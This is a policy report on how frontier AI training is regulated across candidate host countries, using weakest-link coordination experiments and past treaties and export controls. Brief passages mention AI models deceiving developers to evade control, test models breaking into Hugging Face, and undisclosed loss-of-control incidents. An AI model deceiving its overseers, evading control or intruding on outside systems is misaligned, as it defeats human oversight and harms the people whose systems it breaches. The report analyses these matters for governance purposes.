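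These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons such as pathogens, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so two companies can both comply while taking very different amounts of care.

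A developer doesn't need California's permission to start a training run and doesn't have to notify the state beforehand. Its framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using the model inside the company. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. When it releases the model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. After release, it must report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

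The duty to assess internal use is valuable because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Yet OpenAI might not have had to report that intrusion under this law. Loss of control and theft of model weights count as critical incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

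Enforcement is weak too. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about ten minutes of OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would be exempt from the framework requirement.

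New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lawmakers cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act creates a dedicated office within the state's financial regulator, which could give New York more expertise than California has.

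Both laws could be short-lived. A December 2025 presidential order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). California's law also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

### What Washington does without a law

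President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order's statement that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

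Within a month, the government was deciding who could use the leading models. Stratfor reports that, besides having Anthropic's Fable withdrawn, the government pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations vetted by federal officials. On the day OpenAI confirmed this, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department had cleared its Mythos 5 model for a small set of approved organisations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto preapproval regime, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* largely agrees. The description is more credible because the two think tanks have such different politics.

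In practice, then, American rules on release are much stricter than American law, and they are hard to predict. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers. A developer can't design a training run to meet a standard it doesn't know, and another government can't check whether its own standard is equivalent.

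The order also focuses on cyber capabilities and the weeks before release. A review at that stage could keep a dangerous model from the public, but it comes too late to prevent an accident during training or testing.

Developers' own promises cover some of this gap. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories include all five American developers known to have reached the frontier. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim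 to complete a board-level review of compliance by the same date.

Hiring an auditor is easy to verify, but the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups said such commitments go only as far as companies allow. They also accused AI companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. If they are right, an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show will miss the events that matter most for weakest-link risk.

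### Bills that are only proposed

Congress has not passed any of the major proposals for regulating frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

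| Proposed measure | Who would test models? | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, tested before internal or external use | Discussion draft |

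The SAFE AI Act would change the rules most, because it is the only one of the three that directly addresses how fast developers build stronger systems. A federal body could limit how quickly companies increase a model's capabilities or the inputs to developing it, which could include training compute. The government's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the largest training runs could grow about threefold if they double every year, or elevenfold if they grow fivefold a year.

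A federal law could also lower the standard. The three bills leave stronger state laws in place, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override them. In October, Politico published another draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

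### The EU, with France as host

Of the hosts compared here, the European Union imposes the strongest written duties on developers. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They set extra requirements for models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers of large models could therefore have to give notice before training starts.

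The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it in 2025 but is still bound by the Act. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A developer with €20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €600 million, so it has far more reason to worry about this law than about California's.

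The Commission enforces these rules for the whole EU, so France can't loosen them to attract data centres. The 27 member states therefore share one safety standard for general-purpose models, and moving a training run from France to another member wouldn't change the developer's duties.

The Act's main weakness is that it regulates models supplied in Europe more than models trained there. It exempts research and development on a model before the model goes on the market. A foreign company that trained a model in France and never supplied it in Europe would probably fall outside the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can have a model withdrawn from sale, but the Act gives it no explicit power to stop a training run. Prabhakar and colleagues add that the system depends on unfinished technical standards and on regulators having enough staff.

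Thresholds based on compute will also miss more dangerous models over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match Astra with a run below California's threshold in about two years and below the EU's in about four. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is already below both thresholds. The Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk, but California can't do so without changing its law. The California Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and required the state's technology department to recommend updates every year.

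### China

Chinese rules mainly cover services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can demand details of the training data and suspend the service. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, calls this a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use.

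That veto gives little direct protection against weakest-link risk. The measures exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Much of the assessment concerns illegal or politically sensitive content, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into foreign computer networks.

Some Chinese rules do apply earlier. Ethics-review measures from 2023 require outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including the development of models that can mobilise or steer public opinion, which might well cover language models. This review is closer to advance approval than anything in American or European law, although it has a different purpose and there is little public evidence of how it works for frontier runs. An official AI safety framework from 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance.

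Officials in Beijing, like those in Washington, can act without a published AI rule. In 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, even though American law allowed the sale. A government that can do this could presumably stop a training run too. But it might not see a danger in time, and no published rule requires developers to report one.

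### The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

At the end of 2025, none of these three countries had a general AI law that made developers assess catastrophic risk. They regulated data protection, cybercrime and the construction of data centres. Such laws can make a site more secure, but a developer could obey all of them while training a model that was dangerous to other countries.

The UAE has an AI charter with broad principles on safety and human oversight. Two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (a research centre in Abu Dhabi), also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, along with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Signatories promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to hold back a model if they couldn't keep those risks below their own thresholds. The Emirati developers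 are far enough behind the frontier that this promise hasn't really been tested.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has published voluntary ethics principles. A draft law from 2025 would, unusually, let some data centres in the kingdom operate under the law of a foreign customer's country. This could improve safety if the foreign law were stricter. But if that law had no rules on training, the arrangement would add no protection and might make Saudi officials less willing to intervene.

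Malaysia's 2024 guidelines on AI ethics are voluntary too. The government planned to bring an AI bill before parliament in 2026. A duty on data-centre operators to report very large training runs would be especially useful in Malaysia, because a rule aimed only at domestic developers would miss the foreign tenants who use the country's largest site.

Lax rules are not limited to new hosts. Britain, another possible host, relies on existing regulators for each sector, according to Prabhakar and colleagues.

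### Where the weakest standard lies

The new hosts have the weakest rules of their own, but a developer must also obey the rules of its home country and its markets. The next table therefore lists example training runs instead of countries. It includes only binding duties specific to catastrophic or systemic risk.

| Developer and host | Duties that apply |
|---|---|
| OpenAI in Texas | California's, and the EU's for models it supplies there |
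| OpenAI in Abu Dhabi | The same |
| Mistral in France | The EU's |
| Moonshot in China | The EU's for models it supplies there, if they qualify |
| Moonshot in Malaysia | The same |
| An Emirati state laboratory in Abu Dhabi | None, unless it supplies models abroad |

OpenAI and Moonshot have the same duties whichever country hosts their training. The Emirati laboratory would have the weakest standard, but it isn't yet a frontier developer. Among countries that could produce a dangerous frontier system today, China probably has the weakest written standard, because its rules barely cover catastrophic risk and the EU would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets.

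A Chinese training run is not necessarily the most dangerous, because American developers reach new capabilities first and so are the first to face any new danger. Outside California, no binding American rule in force covers how they handle it. The federal government's informal controls might be stricter than any law or might disappear with a change of policy, but nobody outside the government can tell because the standard is secret. Either way, the weakest effective standard today is in the United States or China, the two largest AI powers, and a new host would have the weakest standard only if it got frontier developers of its own.

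### Do developers move to avoid safety rules?

There seems to be no recorded case of a developer moving a frontier training run abroad to avoid a safety rule, although opponents of regulation often warn that strict rules will drive AI training to lax countries.

The clearest cases of training moving abroad involve access to chips. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. They were getting around American limits on chip exports to China. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, roughly 1% of what Astra needed. The same limits explain Moonshot's use of computing power abroad. Hashim and colleagues also report allegations that a company called Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China, which the limits would also explain.

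These cases show that developers can quickly move training elsewhere when a rule blocks something they badly need. American companies have also taken advantage of looser local rules. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI put gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them temporarily without the usual air permit. This gave xAI electricity months earlier.

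Developers have had less to gain from moving to avoid safety rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Meta kept some of its models out of the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, but it was deciding where to release them rather than where to train them. Developers with offices in California train in Texas and Tennessee, but they chose those states for land and power. California's law also makes no exception for models trained elsewhere, so a company can't escape it just by renting machines in another state.

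This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because no country has yet adopted a rule burdensome enough to make moving a training run worthwhile. Moving a run to avoid a $1 million fine would make no sense when the equipment costs billions. A law that delayed each run by six months could give an American developer a reason to move, since the delay could erase its whole lead over the best Chinese developers, which is currently four to eight months.

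The SAFE AI Act could impose delays of that size. Whether developers could then avoid them by moving depends on how Congress writes the Act. If the limits applied only to data centres in the United States, developers could avoid them by renting space in Malaysia. If they applied to American companies wherever they train, a developer would have to move its legal headquarters and many of its staff out of the country, and the US government could still restrict its supply of chips.

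## Laboratory experiments on group size in weakest-link games

Hirshleifer's weakest-link theory assumes that countries will settle on the highest level of care that all of them find worthwhile. Economists have tested this kind of assumption since the 1980s by paying students according to the lowest effort that anyone in their group chooses. Pairs usually reach the highest effort level. Groups of six or more that can't talk almost always end up at or near the lowest, although every member would earn more at the highest.

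### The minimum-effort game

In the minimum-effort game, each player privately picks an effort level, usually a whole number from 1 to 7. A player i who picks eᵢ earns

a × min(e) − b × eᵢ + c

where min(e) is the lowest effort in the group. Each player gains a when that lowest effort rises by one unit and pays b for each unit of their own effort, with a larger than b. The constant c keeps earnings positive. In the classic version a is 20 cents, b is 10 cents and c is 60 cents, which gives these earnings per round (showing three of the seven levels):

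| Own effort | Lowest effort in group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | not possible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | not possible | not possible | $0.70 |

Suppose everyone picks effort level 4. A player who moves up to 5 pays another 10 cents and gains nothing, because the lowest effort is still 4. A player who moves down to 3 saves 10 cents but loses 20, because the lowest effort falls too. Nobody gains by moving alone, so the outcome is an equilibrium. The same is true of the other six equal-effort outcomes, and everyone prefers the one at 7.

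The difficulty is that players can't be sure what the others will pick. If each of the others picks either 7 or 1, picking 7 pays more on average than picking 1 only when the chance that they all pick 7 is above b/a, which is 50% here. With one partner, a player needs to be 50% confident that the partner will pick 7. With two partners who choose independently, the player needs to be 71% confident in each, and with 15, 95%. A higher cost of effort also raises the confidence needed. If b were 18 cents instead of 10, even a player with one partner would need to be 90% confident.

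### Large groups and fixed pairs

The best-known experiment is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's (1990), reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University played ten rounds in groups of 14 to 16. They couldn't talk, and after each round they normally learned only the group's lowest effort. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that first-round choices varied widely, but 72% of the players had dropped to the lowest effort by the tenth round. A single very low choice is enough to pull down the group's minimum, which was 1, the lowest effort allowed, in all seven groups from the fourth round onwards.

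The experimenters then made effort free for some of the groups, so that picking 7 carried no risk. By the fifth round, 96% of players were picking it. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. The players' high effort while it was free didn't last once it cost them money, which is a reason not to read too much into safety promises that have never slowed a developer down.

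Some of the same students later played in pairs. Of those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while those who got a new partner each round showed no clear trend. A player with a fixed partner can pick the highest effort for a round or two and wait for the other to follow, but in a group of 15 this works only if all the others follow.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected the fifth-round results from this experiment and several similar ones.

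| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 2–6 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8–9 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the drop in coordination comes from adding a third player. The experiments differed in their details, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide, but the drop from 86% to 18% is too large to dismiss. If countries behaved like this, adding a third independent link would matter far more than adding a tenth.

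### Adding newcomers one at a time

Weber wanted to know why large firms manage to coordinate when large laboratory groups don't. He suspected it was because firms start small. Each of his sessions had 12 students, but only two played for the first five or six rounds. The others then joined on a schedule everyone knew, almost always one at a time, until all 12 were playing.

In nine sessions the waiting students sat in the room and watched the experimenter write each round's lowest effort on the board. In three sessions they waited elsewhere and joined without knowing what had happened. Five comparison groups played with 12 members from the start, and in all five the lowest effort fell to 1.

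High effort survived in some of the groups whose newcomers had seen the history. In three of the nine, the lowest effort was still 7 when the group reached 12 members. Two more groups reached that size with their lowest effort at 5 and 3 and mostly stayed there. The other four ended at 1, but stayed above 1 until they had at least nine members. The nine groups did much better than the comparison groups, but nine sessions is a small sample. If each session counts as one observation, chance alone would produce a difference this large almost one time in ten.

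All three groups with uninformed newcomers had collapsed to 1 by the time they had eight members. In each session, at least six of the ten newcomers picked less than 7 in their first round, so no single entrant was to blame. A newcomer who hasn't seen the group's history has to guess how the others will play, as players do in the first round of any game. The existing members know this, so they have a reason to lower their own effort too. Newcomers therefore have to know the history, and the existing members have to know that they do.

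Growth was risky even when participants could see the group's history. Across all 12 growing groups, the lowest effort fell 34 times, 24 of them just as somebody joined. One group seemed to develop a convention that the lowest effort drops by one whenever the group grows, and some members began lowering their effort in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let a "manager" decide when to add people. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and effort dropped. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members, one with a lowest effort of 6 and the other with 7.

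In *Maintaining Efficiency while Integrating Entrants from Lower Performing Groups*, Salmon and Weber (2017) studied players who moved from an unsuccessful group into a successful one, unlike Weber's newcomers, who had not learned bad habits elsewhere. They compared free entry with two restrictions, a limit of one entrant per round and an entry exam. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing environments*, found that both restrictions helped, mostly because they kept the existing members' effort high.

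### When nobody knows how much is enough

In the minimum-effort game, if everybody takes a little more care, the benefit always rises a little. Some dangers instead have a threshold below which precautions fail. A 2024 experiment in Vienna put students in groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Under the weakest-link rule, everybody lost €15 unless every member contributed at least a threshold number of tokens. The threshold was 15 in some groups. In others it was a random number between 10 and 20, which the players learned only afterwards. Other groups played under a sum rule, where only the group's total mattered.

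Every group first played without communicating. The experimenters then reshuffled the groups, and the players exchanged non-binding pledges before a second round. The table gives the average chance of avoiding the loss.

| Rule | Pledges? | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | No | 30% | 2% |
| Weakest link | Yes | 90% | 15% |
| Sum | No | 30% | 37% |
| Sum | Yes | 60% | 50% |

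Groups of ten strangers nearly always succeeded under the weakest-link rule when they knew the threshold and could make pledges. When the threshold was uncertain, they no longer succeeded reliably, even though average contributions hardly changed. About 5% of players contributed nothing under uncertainty, and the others could not make up for them. If one person in 20 behaves like that, a group of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one such person, compared with about 10% for a pair. In the experiment, 40% of the ten-person groups were certain to fail because at least one member had contributed less than the smallest possible threshold.

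Narrowing the threshold's range to between 14 and 16 raised the average chance of success with pledges to 46%. The value of pledges may also depend on who makes them. The Vienna students mostly kept theirs, but people in an earlier, similar experiment that used the sum rule contributed only about half of what they had promised.

Frontier AI looks more like the uncertain case, since nobody knows how much testing or security is enough to prevent a disaster. Governments can agree on a precise rule, such as a list of tests that every developer must run before training continues. This would give everybody the same target, but the target might still be too low. The players in Vienna could have removed the uncertainty by all contributing the full 20 tokens, and 35% of those in the weakest-link groups pledged to do so. But a full contribution is expensive, and it is worthless if even one other player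 contributes less.

### Ways to restore coordination

Many economists concluded from the early experiments that coordination failure is common. In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) reviewed the later experiments and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. They found that groups coordinate better when effort costs less, when the top outcome pays more, when players keep the same partners, and when they can see one another's choices or talk beforehand.

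Groups also seem to do better when players can raise their effort in small steps. With 101 effort levels to choose from instead of seven, groups tended to drift upwards, probably because a slight increase costs little if nobody follows. In two other experiments players had to pay to take part, and the failures disappeared, presumably because nobody would pay a fee and then aim for the worst outcome. Admitting foreign inspectors might send a similar signal, because a government that planned to cut corners would have more to lose from inspections.

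The survey shows that coordination failure can be remedied, but not how often the remedies are present in real life. Devetag and Ortmann themselves say this literature has paid little attention to whether its results apply elsewhere. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, are less optimistic about the standard remedies. They say communication has a mixed record in all but very small groups, and that stable, fully efficient outcomes are virtually absent in groups of more than seven.

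Their own remedy worked even in groups of 24. In each round, players chose an effort level and the people they wanted to deal with, and two players interacted only if both agreed. Earnings depended on the lowest effort among a player's own partners and rose in proportion to the number of partners. Players who chose high effort soon excluded those who chose low effort, who then raised their effort to get back in. Eventually everybody chose 7 and dealt with everybody else.

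Players who excluded others often reduced their own earnings, because they earned less with each partner they lost. In a group of eight where half pick 7 and half pick 5, a player who picks 7 earns 90 points in the round by keeping everyone and only about 56 by dropping the four who pick 5. Dropping them leaves the player better off overall only if they later raise their effort. If seven players pick 7 and one picks 1, dropping the one who picks 1 immediately raises a remaining player's earnings from 10 points to about 111. A player whom everyone excludes earns nothing.

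This remedy only partly applies to AI. In the game, careful players are safe as soon as they stop dealing with the careless one, but a country that cuts trade with a reckless developer's host is still exposed to a pathogen or cyberattack from there. Exclusion gives the same protection only if it removes the ability to cause harm, as withholding chips might for a new host. Withholding chips would do much less against China, which already has enough for a frontier run, and nobody can exclude the United States.

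### From students to states

The experiments suggest that a small group of hosts that may grow should set a high standard while it has only two or three members, admit others slowly, and make sure that each newcomer sees what the existing members do. Weber's groups grew from pairs that had already reached or nearly reached the top level of effort, but the United States and China have no common standard to pass on. Their written rules on catastrophic risk are thin, so a new host that copied them would learn that low effort is normal.

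New hosts also can't see much of the record, because the American testing framework and most of developers' internal safety work are still secret. This is closer to the sessions in which newcomers waited in another room. Inspections or shared incident reports could serve the same purpose as the experimenter's board, as long as all the hosts believed them.

The United States could act as a manager by using chip exports to control how fast new host countries appear. Weber's managers could start again after growing their groups too quickly, but a supplier can't take back a million chips as easily. The United States also has commercial and diplomatic reasons to sell chips that have little to do with how ready the existing hosts are for another.

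The number of players in the real game depends on who decides how careful to be. If each company decides for itself, there are at least 11 players, counting only the American and Chinese developers at or within a year of the frontier. In the experiments without communication, groups that started at about that size always failed, and only some of those that Weber grew from pairs succeeded. If the American and Chinese governments set binding rules for their own companies, the number is closer to two. The laboratory results are therefore a stronger argument for national regulation than for keeping new countries out.

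Unlike most of the students, states can negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish cheating. Government decisions also usually involve many people, and Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams coordinated better than individuals did. But larger groups may be less able to build institutions. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let players in a public-goods experiment set up institutions to punish free riders or enforce commitments. Groups almost never succeeded in forming one once their size rose from four to eight or twelve. This suggests it would be easier to set up an inspection system before the number of hosts grows, although it isn't a forecast for treaties, because diplomats have more time and experience than experimental subjects.

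Students in these experiments also have equal power, face identical costs and can try again after a bad round. If caution costs one government more than the others, agreement may require payments as well as trust. Experiments in which groups learn by failing don't show how governments could avoid a disaster that might happen only once.

Rivalry is the biggest difference between the game and AI development. Players earn nothing for being ahead, so a player who trusts the others has no reason to undercut them. Suppose that two players with the classic payoffs also earn 15 cents for each unit by which their effort is below the other's, as a careless developer might gain by releasing a model sooner. If both pick 7, they still earn $1.30 each, but a player who drops to 1 while the other stays at 7 earns $1.60. Picking 1 is now the best choice whatever the other player does, so both pick it and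 earn 70 cents each, even if they trust each other or have a shared history. This happens whenever the reward for each unit of undercutting exceeds a − b, which is 10 cents here.

Laboratory experiments can't show whether the United States and China are past that point, because that depends on the two countries' incentives. The success of fixed pairs is encouraging if they aren't, but if they are, voluntary restraint would fail even with only two hosts, and an agreement would have to make undercutting unprofitable through inspections and penalties. Even the students may have had a slight motive to undercut each other. Effort fell in the last rounds of several of Weber's successful groups, and he suggests that some players may have wanted to do better than the others before the game ended.

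## The record of agreements and export rules among a few states

Past agreements are a better guide than laboratory games to how governments behave when only a few of them supply a dangerous technology. In two of the closest cases, nuclear equipment in the 1970s and ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1980s, the suppliers reached a first agreement within about three years. But how strict each agreement was seems to have depended more on the suppliers' interests than on their number.

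### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting privately in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They drew up a list of nuclear materials and equipment that they would export only if the buyer promised not to use them for explosives and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect them. They also agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The group had grown to 15 members by the time it published these guidelines in 1978.

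The small membership probably helped. Seven delegations could talk in secret, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. France dropped plans to sell plutonium plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but it was also under heavy American pressure, so the group was not the only cause.

But the least willing founders set the level of restraint, as the minimum rule predicts. Some members wanted buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspectors, including those the buyers had built themselves. France and West Germany refused, so the guidelines covered only the items supplied. The group adopted the stricter condition in 1992, even though it had grown from seven members to more than 25. By then both holdouts had changed their own policies, and the 1991 Gulf War had changed what members wanted by exposing a secret Iraqi weapons programme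 that relied on imported industrial equipment.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, so growth has made its rules harder to change. But the best-known exceptions came from its strongest members rather than from careless newcomers. In 2008 the United States persuaded the others to exempt India, even though India kept some of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors. China, a member since 2004, later sold Pakistan two more reactors, arguing that an older contract covered them.

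Countries outside the group were a bigger problem. Pakistan never joined, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya until Western governments intercepted a shipment in 2003. Smuggled AI chips also pass through countries whose officials may not know what is in the crates. Still, only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first bomb since 1975, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Security guarantees and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also explain part of that record.

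The founding nuclear suppliers limited what other countries could buy and gave up none of their own weapons. By that precedent, the United States and China might agree fairly easily to keep frontier training out of third countries. But most of the current risk comes from the developers in those two countries, and the comparison with AI doesn't extend to restraining them, because the nuclear suppliers never had to agree to similar limits on themselves.

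### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Most were made in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to a complete phase-out.

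The Montreal Protocol's trade measures gave other countries a reason to join. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers, and a manufacturer couldn't escape the limits by moving its factory abroad and selling back to members. Members also offered reluctant countries money, as Varian's weakest-link model implies they should. In 1990 they set up a fund of $160 million to help poorer countries switch to substitutes, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by the end of 1992, and by 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

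The protocol took effect once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Such a clause is useful when a few countries account for most of the problem, because small countries can't delay the agreement. The clause would need changing for AI, because the United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power and would meet a two-thirds threshold by itself. An agreement could then take effect without China.

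CFCs were also an easier problem than AI. Each tonne adds a little to the damage, so the sum rule applies, and the few countries that lagged did limited harm. The United States had good reason to act whatever others did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans would be about 170 times the costs under the Montreal Protocol, and about 65 times the costs if the United States made the same cuts alone. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, whereas a developer that slows down a training run has no replacement product to sell in the meantime.

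Cheating could be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012. Other researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The ozone layer could tolerate a six-year delay, but a single dangerous training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere and might do its harm within months.

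Import bans would also protect members less, since they can't keep out cyberattacks or copied model weights. The Montreal Protocol's export ban is a better precedent, because chips are physical goods made in even fewer factories than CFCs were.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In January 2025, the United States came closer than any other government has to deciding by itself how many countries could host frontier training. The Biden administration, in its last week, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could get essentially none. Nearly all other countries were in the middle tier and faced limits on their purchases.

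The basic limit for each middle-tier country was about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027. An approved local company could install up to 320,000 in one such country by the end of 2027. An approved American cloud company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

These limits would have restricted hosts without excluding them. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents, about what Google owned at the end of 2025, could have put 350,000 of them in one middle-tier country, enough for a training run like GPT-6 Astra's. But neither route would have allowed the full Stargate UAE cluster of two million. To stay within 7%, its American owner would have needed about 29 million H100-equivalents, more than existed worldwide in March 2026. Malaysia's Nusajaya site, with 584,000, would also have exceeded one local company's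 allowance.

The rule drew protests from American chip and cloud companies and from governments in the middle tier. It put ten European Union member states in the top tier and left the others, such as Poland and Portugal, outside it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries it had downgraded. The announcement came the same week as the president's chip deals in the Gulf.

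Because the United States acted alone, it could write the rule without negotiating with other countries, and its next government could drop it just as quickly. Nobody enforced the limits, so there is no evidence of whether they would have limited the number of host countries or just increased smuggling.

### American chip exports in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 and introduced new controls. Under one of them, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world if they know it will rent a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Computing for shopping and social media recommendations is exempt.

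The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many chips would take more than 50 years to train a model like Astra. Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't stay below the threshold by spreading its work over several of them. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above this level have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

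The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The licence requirement largely ends the light supervision that made Malaysia unusual among new hosts. A Singaporean operator such as DayOne, which owns Nusajaya, now needs American permission for its next shipment. It can keep running the chips it has, as long as it doesn't rent too many of them to Chinese customers. The United States can therefore veto new or larger sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, as it already could in Saudi Arabia.

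The bureau says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, with import restrictions or a lower status in its export system. This adapts the diffusion rule's logic, with tiers that depend partly on a government's behaviour. The penalties would target governments that let chips reach China, not those that allow careless training.

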